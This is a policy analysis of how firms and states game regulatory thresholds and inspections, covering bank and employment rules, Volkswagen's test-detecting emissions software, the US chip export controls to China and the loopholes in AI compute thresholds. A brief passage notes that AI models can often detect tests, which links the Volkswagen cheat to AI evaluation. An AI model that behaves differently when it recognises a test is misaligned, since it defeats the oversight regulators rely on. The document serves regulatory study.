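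The companies shrank their float mainly by paying out cash to shareholders and borrowing to replace it. Companies just below a threshold were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the float is measured, but not in the next one. Their investment and operations didn't change, but they had more debt and disclosed less.

To turn the bunching into a dollar cost, Ewens and colleagues had to assume how much the extra debt harms a company, and their estimate depends on that assumption. Columbia Business School, where two of them work, reports that the final estimate of compliance costs was 1.2 to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. Most companies avoid crossing a threshold for only a few years, and Ewens points out that a company's ultimate goal is to grow.

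The study also gives a reason not to treat bunching as a sign that firms will take bigger steps to avoid a rule. Ewens and colleagues calculate that the costs of these rules explain only about 7% of the fall in the number of American companies going public, which politicians and business groups have long blamed on regulation. Companies rearranged their finances to escape the rules, but the rules had little effect on the much bigger decision of whether to go public. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that trims a training run to avoid an audit isn't necessarily close to moving abroad.

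### Banks near the Dodd-Frank lines

American bank regulation has many size thresholds, which the Congressional Research Service describes in its report *Over the Line*. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, added or raised several, including thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks slightly below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks did. Slower growth could have other causes, but investors also reacted to the law as if they expected it to cost banks above the thresholds more.

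Banks approaching the regulatory threshold of $10 billion in assets slowed their growth by taking in fewer new deposits, and earned a lower return while they waited. Many then crossed the threshold in a single step by buying another bank. This makes sense when much of the cost of regulation is fixed, because a bank that has to pay it anyway would rather spread it over $13 billion of assets than $10.1 billion.

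In 2019 regulators replaced the single category above $50 billion with four categories that add requirements in smaller steps. Bunching below $50 billion declined, but banks began to gather below the new lines at $100 billion and $250 billion. Smaller steps probably reduce the incentive to avoid each line, but they didn't end avoidance.

Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported anecdotes of banks staying just below the size thresholds above $10 billion, or waiting to cross them through a big merger. It found no systematic evidence either way, because there were only a handful of banks that size. Anyone studying AI developers will have the same small-sample problem.

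### Landowners and the woodpecker

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the American South. The Endangered Species Act prohibits landowners with woodpeckers in their trees from harming the birds or damaging their habitat, which can rule out logging. Owners can legally avoid the restriction by cutting their pines before the trees are old enough to attract woodpeckers, which leaves the birds with fewer places to nest.

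Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They used the distance to known woodpecker colonies as a measure of how likely each owner was to face restrictions. Owners of plots closer to woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them at a younger age. The obvious weakness is that colonies aren't randomly located. Land near them may have better timber or different owners, and Lueck and Michael could adjust only for the differences they had data on. Daowei Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (2004) similarly found that owners who knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile were 25% more likely to cut.

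Preparations to enforce a law can prompt people to race ahead of it, as happened in one North Carolina town. In 2006 federal officials began mapping woodpecker sites in Boiling Spring Lakes, where the birds had been living for years. Owners hurried to clear their land before the maps were finished. The New York Times reported that September that the town had issued 368 logging permits since February, most of them to people without building permits. The Endangered Species Act was more than 30 years old by then, but the maps would now show the government where the birds were.

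Officials had found a partial remedy elsewhere in the state. Under "safe harbor" agreements, which began there in 1995, the government promises owners who look after woodpecker habitat that additional birds won't bring additional restrictions. It gives up some control over future woodpeckers in order to preserve the trees they need. These agreements put into practice the commitment that the ratchet theory recommends, and they work partly because each one is in writing and covers a particular piece of land.

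### Coal and the climate bill that failed

Sinn's prediction that expected climate policy makes people burn more fuel now is hard to test, because nobody can see how much they would have burned otherwise. Derek Lemoine's *Green Expectations* (2017) tests it indirectly, using coal prices around the collapse of a US climate bill. The Senate's effort to pass the bill broke down in April 2010 when Lindsey Graham, its main Republican supporter, unexpectedly withdrew. The bill would have limited emissions only from 2013, so if it had no effect before then, its collapse shouldn't have changed the price of coal for near-term delivery.

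But coal futures rose. Lemoine attributes this to storage. While the bill looked likely to pass, owners of coal stockpiles wanted to run them down before 2013, so they sold more and power plants burned more. Once the bill was in trouble, it was worth keeping coal for later, which left less on the market and pushed up the price. On this account, the possibility of a law had been increasing emissions.

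The evidence is clever, but it relies heavily on how markets moved around a single piece of news, Graham's withdrawal. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had sunk in the Gulf of Mexico two days earlier, which may also have moved energy markets. Lemoine also infers the change in emissions from prices and storage.

*Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) examined the years between the passage of America's acid rain programme in 1990 and its start in 1995. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts. Power plants may have burned a little more coal, but the study found no evidence that they used more of the high-sulphur coal the law targeted. Existing regulations and market conditions seem to have limited their response. An expected rule can therefore give people an incentive to rush with little effect, if they are already tied to contracts, equipment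 or other rules.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the 2000s, Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which had strict limits on nitrogen oxides. Its engineers could not meet the limits at an acceptable cost without making the cars worse to own, so they wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

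The software could easily recognise a test because official tests took place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers, and followed a published sequence of speeds. It checked signals including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. A car that speeds up and slows down on schedule for 20 minutes while nobody touches the steering wheel is almost certainly being tested. On the road, the same car could emit up to 40 times the legal limit.

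Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars sold under America's stricter rules were clean in real use. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In the results, published in 2014, a BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times.

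Regulators then needed more than a year to get an admission. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. Finally, American regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, shortly before the cars were due to go on sale. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

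Regulators had been warned in 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled a case with the US government over software that kept emissions low during tests and let them rise on the motorway. Yet officials continued to approve new cars mainly on the standard laboratory test. The cars really were clean in the laboratory, so a better laboratory wouldn't have helped much. A test in conditions that Volkswagen's software had not been written to recognise exposed the cheating, and the threat of losing next year's sales made the company confess.

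In this scandal, a large, closely regulated company with a reputation to protect cheated on tests for years, and the official test results did not reveal it. We can't infer from a single case how often companies cheat.

### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

A drastic way to restrict a technology is to destroy the site where people are developing it. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for a bomb.

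Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources and interviewed Iraqi scientists, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor backfired. By her account, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option before the attack but had no dedicated programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein set one up in secret. Iraq gave up on producing plutonium in a reactor, which is hard to hide, and worked on enriching uranium instead. This was slower and technically harder, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

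International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site throughout the 1980s. They checked the materials and buildings that Iraq had declared and found the accounts in order. The extent of Iraq's secret nuclear work came out only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

Some dispute this reading. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam was already telling colleagues in the late 1970s that a nuclear weapon would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel. If he was going to pursue one anyway, the attack may mainly have delayed him. Defenders of the strike add that without it Iraq might have had a bomb by 1990, when it invaded Kuwait. Their opponents reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium and that French technicians and inspectors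 would have noticed any attempt.

People will probably keep arguing about whether the strike was worth it, because no one can know what Iraq would have done without it. The two sides disagree less about what Iraq did next. It moved to a method that was easier to conceal and meanwhile kept the inspected site in good order.

### Firms that reported themselves

Closer attention from the government has so far mostly led people to hide something or to hurry, but there is also good evidence that it can lead companies to report their own violations. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that used this programme with facilities that didn't. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently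 been through an inspection or another enforcement action, or if they were in states that gave immunity for violations a company disclosed.

Inspectors tend to visit places where they expect trouble, so some of the inspected facilities may have had more violations to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the typical violation companies reported was minor compared with those the agency's inspectors uncovered, and often concerned paperwork. A company can use a self-reporting programme like this to look cooperative while hiding serious violations.

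In a second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short checked whether facilities were using small confessions as cover. They found that regulators did inspect facilities less after those facilities had reported themselves. But the facilities went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that most of them were not doing this.

Secret price-fixing is a harder test because the companies have committed a crime and taken care to hide it. Since 1978, the US Department of Justice has offered leniency to companies that confess, but at first it kept so much discretion that few took the risk, and it received about one application a year. In August 1993 it made the offer much more predictable. The first company to confess before an investigation began would automatically escape prosecution, along with any of its staff who cooperated,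 and companies could still receive leniency after an investigation had started. Applications rose to more than one a month.

More confessions could just mean more cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller tried to distinguish better detection from an increase in cartels, using all the cartel cases the department brought over 20 years. The number of cartels discovered rose soon after the change and later fell below its old level, as one would expect if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimates that the programme raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. These estimates depend on his model because undetected cartels can't be counted, but the rise and fall in discoveries is in the records.

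Leniency works because only the first cartel member to confess gets full protection, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The US Justice Department had run a leniency programme for 15 years with few results when it revised the programme in 1993, mainly by making companies more certain of what they would get for confessing.

### What carries over to AI developers

The threshold cases are the closest match to current AI law. Like a French employer, a developer adds up the regulated number itself. It can also get more out of a training run that stays under the threshold, as French firms got more out of their workers with longer hours. But in the examples here, the companies that shrank to avoid a rule were at most about a quarter above its threshold. That fits the prediction that a fixed burden mainly deters developers that would go slightly over. The burdens in these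 industries were modest, however, and a rule that seriously limited what a developer could build would be worth avoiding even for developers far above the threshold.

There are too few AI developers for statistics to reveal much, so officials will have to examine individual cases. A regulator could investigate every company that trains a model near the threshold, whereas labour inspectors could not investigate every French firm with 49 employees. The regulator would need a second record to compare with the developer's own, as social security data provided in France. It could use cloud providers' bills and chip purchases, unless the developer owns its data centres and nobody else records how much computing it does.

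The woodpecker case applies to AI when a developer can do something irreversible before a rule takes effect. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is like cutting down a tree, because anyone can keep a copy. But a company that releases a model through its own website can withdraw it later. Officials also create a timing problem like the one in Boiling Spring Lakes when they announce that they'll start measuring something next year, because developers then have a year to change it.

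Volkswagen's method of cheating needs only a test that the product can detect, and AI models can often detect tests. The West Virginia engineers caught Volkswagen because they could obtain an ordinary Jetta and drive it wherever they liked. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model on sale to the public, but not one that a developer uses only internally, so the regulator needs its own access to those models.

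Iraq is a poor comparison for a company. It was a dictatorship with its own territory and army, and scientists who talked risked their lives. An AI company has investors and suppliers, and its employees can resign and speak to a journalist. The case may be a better guide to how a government would react if another country tried to stop its AI programme by force. But inspecting only what has been declared is a weakness in either setting, and unreleased models are the easiest thing for a developer to leave undeclared.

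The confession programmes are the most encouraging evidence here, but they are the hardest to apply to AI developers. American companies reported themselves when they had recently dealt with inspectors, which few AI developers have done. Cartel members confessed because their partners might do so first and because executives could go to prison. A developer that understates a test result has no partners in the offence, and under the state laws it risks a fine it can easily pay. But its employees could report the violation before it does, so protecting and rewarding those who do would probably do more than offering the company leniency.

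## What chip export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. No other restriction on the inputs to AI has been in force as long, and the industry has responded in most of the ways the theory predicts. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made new ones that fell just below the limits. Chinese companies stocked up on chips before restrictions took effect, smuggled them in and rented computers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, has revised them repeatedly to catch up.

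### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second limit was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

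A chip below either limit needed no licence, so Nvidia reduced interconnect speed, which its customers would miss less than processing speed. About a month after the rule came out, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same to the newer H100 and sold it as the H800. Chinese developers could work with the slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to use the chips efficiently.

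In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test and renamed the score "total processing performance". Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China. The bureau also began to measure performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence if it scored at least 1,600. Without this second rule, a manufacturer could have split one big chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and packaged them together.

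Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just under these limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. This requirement began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of 2.9, so the notification requirement did not apply to it either.

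| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (GB per second) | Performance density | Licence needed, 2022 rule | Licence needed, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

All three Chinese versions are examples of threshold gaming, but buyers gave up much more with some than with others. The H800 kept all of the H100's score, while the H20 kept only 15% of it. The H20 did have more memory than the H100 and faster access to it, which helps when running a finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with about as much combined computing power as 220,000 H100s. That comes to roughly $82,000 for one H100's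 worth of computing. In two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturers' price of an actual H100 was about $25,000. Part of the difference paid for the H20's memory, but buyers still got much less computing for their money. Nvidia reduced its chips' specifications to fit the limit both times, but the second limit was on something that developers found harder to do without.

The ratchet effect appears in this history too. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around a limit and enable AI work in China, she would control the new chip the next day. But the government waited until April 2025 to require licences for the H20. The government relented that July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

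The bureau has since loosened the limits for some stronger chips. In January 2026 it began case-by-case review of applications to sell the H200, an improved H100. The conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the number sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

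### Buying before a deadline

Chinese companies that expected tighter rules had good reason to buy early, because the controls applied to sales and not to chips already in China. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The companies worried that the US would tighten the rules, which it did two months later. But ChatGPT had recently increased demand for chips worldwide, so the companies would probably have placed many of these orders anyway.

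An early purchase can also look like a reaction to a rule when it wasn't one. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, bought around 10,000 A100s for its own trading and research before the first controls. They became a stockpile when the government restricted the chip.

Officials can limit the rush by giving less notice. The October 2023 rule was supposed to take effect after 30 days, which is long enough to fly a lot of chips to China, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its main AI chips applied immediately. If officials give no notice, though, sellers can be left with goods they made for buyers who can no longer receive them.

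### Smuggling estimates

Estimates of chip smuggling into China have grown sharply. In October 2023, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of restricted chips into the country that year, or possibly a few thousand. In June 2025, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) announced an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024. They multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each handled in a year, relying on reporters who had spoken to some of the sellers. A ChinaTalk analyst later extended their estimate to 2025.

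Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate of the number of smuggled chips, calculating it once from the export side and once from the Chinese side. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which together had the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. It then reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and increased it for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it used a version of Grunewald and Fist's method. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The central estimates were 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

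| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both later ones borrow from Grunewald and Fist. The largest unknown in Epoch AI's calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a central guess of 25% based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total number of smuggled chips would be ten times the known number if the true share is 10%, but only 1.25 times if it is 80%.

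Two cases account for nearly 90% of the known chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. As with the French headcounts, comparing two records revealed the discrepancy. The comparison doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's reached China.

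Trade statistics offer a third way to compare records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in China's figures as Taiwanese. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to ship. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted chips total more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power about a million H100s and their servers. They sell this kind of data, so they benefit from striking findings, and most of the evidence behind the total is private.

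A stricter rule can also push buyers towards smugglers. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of AI chips in China while the H20 was banned between April and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, a fifth of that of all the H20s China had imported legally before the ban. Smugglers were already active before the ban, so it can't have caused all of these sales. Many of the chips were B200s, which are newer and much faster than the H20.

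Enforcement is difficult partly because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. US authorities can prosecute an exporter or front company within their jurisdiction, but they can't raid a dealer in Shenzhen.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually get the same chips legally by renting time on them in another country. The controls covered exports of the chips, and a Malaysian data centre that let a Chinese customer log in was not exporting anything to China. Since November 2023, selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has required a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. But a company could avoid this by renting from a foreign owner.

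In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of data. They used the data to train a model on about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia. Training models where the chips already are is much easier than smuggling the chips into China.

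The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this route on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Running constantly at their rated speed, that many chips would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and over four years to reach 10^26.

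The rule adds together data centres that work as one system, because a customer could otherwise have rented slightly less than the threshold at each of ten centres. It also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. The bureau added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to American companies that meet reporting conditions.

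This rule also covers data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. They have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau could do little about chips already in China, but a data centre in Malaysia will want to buy more American chips, so it has a reason to comply. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that some operators who took on Chinese customers now want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and that lenders have paused financing for similar projects.

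Some loopholes remain. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a customer. The same chips can train a chatbot, so a company could claim a cluster is for recommendations and use it for something else. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company wanted at least 51% of its overseas cloud partners' business to come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a share of revenue. The quota looks like voluntary restraint meant to head off a law, but the government still issued the rule. The restraint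 also looks modest, since a cloud company could have met the quota with nearly half its revenue coming from China.

### A leaky control can still bind

Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If the controls had no effect, smuggled chips would cost about the same as legal ones. So even when smuggling succeeds, the controls make computing much more expensive for Chinese buyers, who get fewer chips for the same money.

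Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. This implies that China had around 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips. Its share was low partly because China itself restricted H20 imports. At the top of the estimate's range, smugglers supplied more computing power than legal imports and Chinese factories combined, which would be a serious failure of enforcement even if China still had far less than the United States.

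China's domestic chips are a long way from replacing Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips. Construction began in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about an eighth of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

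Huawei can't catch up quickly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, giving it roughly 100 times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, similarly estimates that even if Huawei multiplied its production by a hundred by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia.

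Chinese developers can train on Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts they will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so training on them costs more.

Efficiency gains weaken a chip control meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability, but do less harm to one meant to preserve an American lead. Sceptics think that the number of chips is the wrong thing to focus on. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that shortages have pushed Chinese companies to use memory better and to train on synthetic (computer-generated) data. It also argues that the race is increasingly about getting AI into wide use, where smaller models may be enough. DeepSeek's work with the H800 supports the point about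 efficiency. But American companies can adopt DeepSeek's methods once it publishes them, and they have more chips to use them on. Rules for AI developers that rely on a compute threshold also aim to keep capability below a fixed level, so they are more exposed to this problem than controls meant to preserve a lead.

### Differences from rules on developers

The concern with enforcement capacity is how companies behave while a government has powers it is not using, but chip export controls have mostly been in force. The evidence on this behavior therefore comes from the gaps between rules, when buyers and sellers could see that more might follow. The orders of 2023 and Nvidia's quota in November 2026 fit the theory, but two episodes are weak evidence. The one sweeping restriction the government did hold back was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing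 for AI chips. The bureau never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how companies would have adapted.

The controls also target a rival country, which affects how much evasion occurs and what form it takes. China has no reason to help American investigators, and it wants Huawei to replace Nvidia. An American developer that breaks an American law would probably find large-scale concealment harder than a smuggler does, because its offices, bank accounts and executives are within the regulator's reach. Moving model development to another country is a separate problem that involves more than chips.

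Nvidia, which sells chips, was the first company to adapt to the export controls, and it did not have to hide how it did so. It published the specifications of the A800 and H20, so officials could see exactly how it had fitted them to the rule and could change the rule in response. A developer that shrinks a training run to stay under a threshold does not publish how that run differs from the one it had planned. Nvidia's redesigns are therefore some of the easiest cases of threshold gaming to observe, yet the US Bureau of Industry and Security took about a year to close the gap that the A800 used.

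## Compute thresholds and other numerical limits on AI

The compute used to train an AI model is harder to check than a chip's speed, which is listed on its data sheet. Training compute accumulates over months on thousands of machines, and someone has to decide which work counts. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, which has traditionally used the most compute, the model learns to predict text. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. A developer near a threshold has a strong interest in which of these stages the law counts.

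### How the laws count compute

California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model and another 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the law's threshold of 10^26.

The EU AI Act also uses a cumulative total. Its recitals, the explanatory passages that open an EU law, list pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as work to include. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25. A company that can't find out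 the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

The one-third rule keeps the many businesses that make small changes to a model from becoming its provider. It also seems to leave a gap, since two unconnected companies could each add 30% to the same model's training compute, one after the other, without either becoming its provider.

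### What the counts leave out

Some techniques make a model more capable while adding little to its official training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of them in relation to President Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act. The paper predates California's passage of SB 53.

Biden's order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning begins to produce a statistically significant improvement in performance, about 2%, at 14.4% of the original compute. Under their rule, the developer with the 9 × 10^25 run could use up to 1.35 × 10^25 for fine-tuning without adding to its total. If it used 1.3 × 10^25, its official total would still be 9 × 10^25, although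 it had used 1.03 × 10^26. If it used 1.4 × 10^25, all of the fine-tuning would count and the official total would jump to 1.04 × 10^26.

California's rule has no such jump because it counts everything. The 15% figure comes from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge. It is probably also out of date, because developers have since learned to get far more out of the later stages of training.

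Reusing an earlier model is a bigger loophole. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" and can match it using a fraction of the compute. Neither Biden's order nor the EU Act made clear whether to count this reuse when the teacher is below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume it can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as up to 2 × 10^26. But the actual saving may be much smaller, and a developer that reused very little of an older model could fairly object to a tenfold adjustment.

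A developer may also keep the teacher model private and sell only the student. Under SB 53, a company that trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. But if the student took only 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company has no duty to publish a report on it unless officials add the teacher's compute to the student's.

Developers can also enlarge a finished model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP this way would therefore be equivalent to one trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the low end of the range, or 1.7 × 10^26 at the high end. It would be hard to write a rule that accounts for a range that wide.

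Their last technique is to use more compute to run the model, for instance by having it work on each question for longer. Running it with 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute can usually replace about 100 times as much training. That would be ruinously expensive for a company serving millions of chatbot users, but a developer could afford it for a few valuable problems, including those in its own research. Training thresholds don't count this compute.

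### The Claude models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. He said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. If so, these models are below California's threshold, which also counts compute used after pretraining.

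Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published more of the company's internal data the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan also thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its research.

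McCandlish said "most" models, which suggests that at least one used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the backslashN thread, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26 and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus are below it. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on release applies to each frontier model separately, so Anthropic can release a Claude model below the threshold without a report. Anthropic publishes these reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods would not have to.

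### Efficiency or threshold gaming

Some of the best AI models in the world now fall below the compute threshold in American state law, as they would if their developers were trying to escape it. But the evidence that Anthropic did this on purpose is weak. A developer gaming the threshold should stop just short of it, at perhaps 9.5 × 10^25 operations, because using less compute makes a model less capable. Anthropic reports that many of its models used much less than that.

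The company also volunteered the information and, as 机器之心 reports, has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25, which would bring many of its own models under the law. A company that had shrunk its models to avoid the law would be unlikely to draw attention to the result, although asking for a lower threshold commits the company to little, and a company that already complies might welcome a rule that burdens its rivals more.

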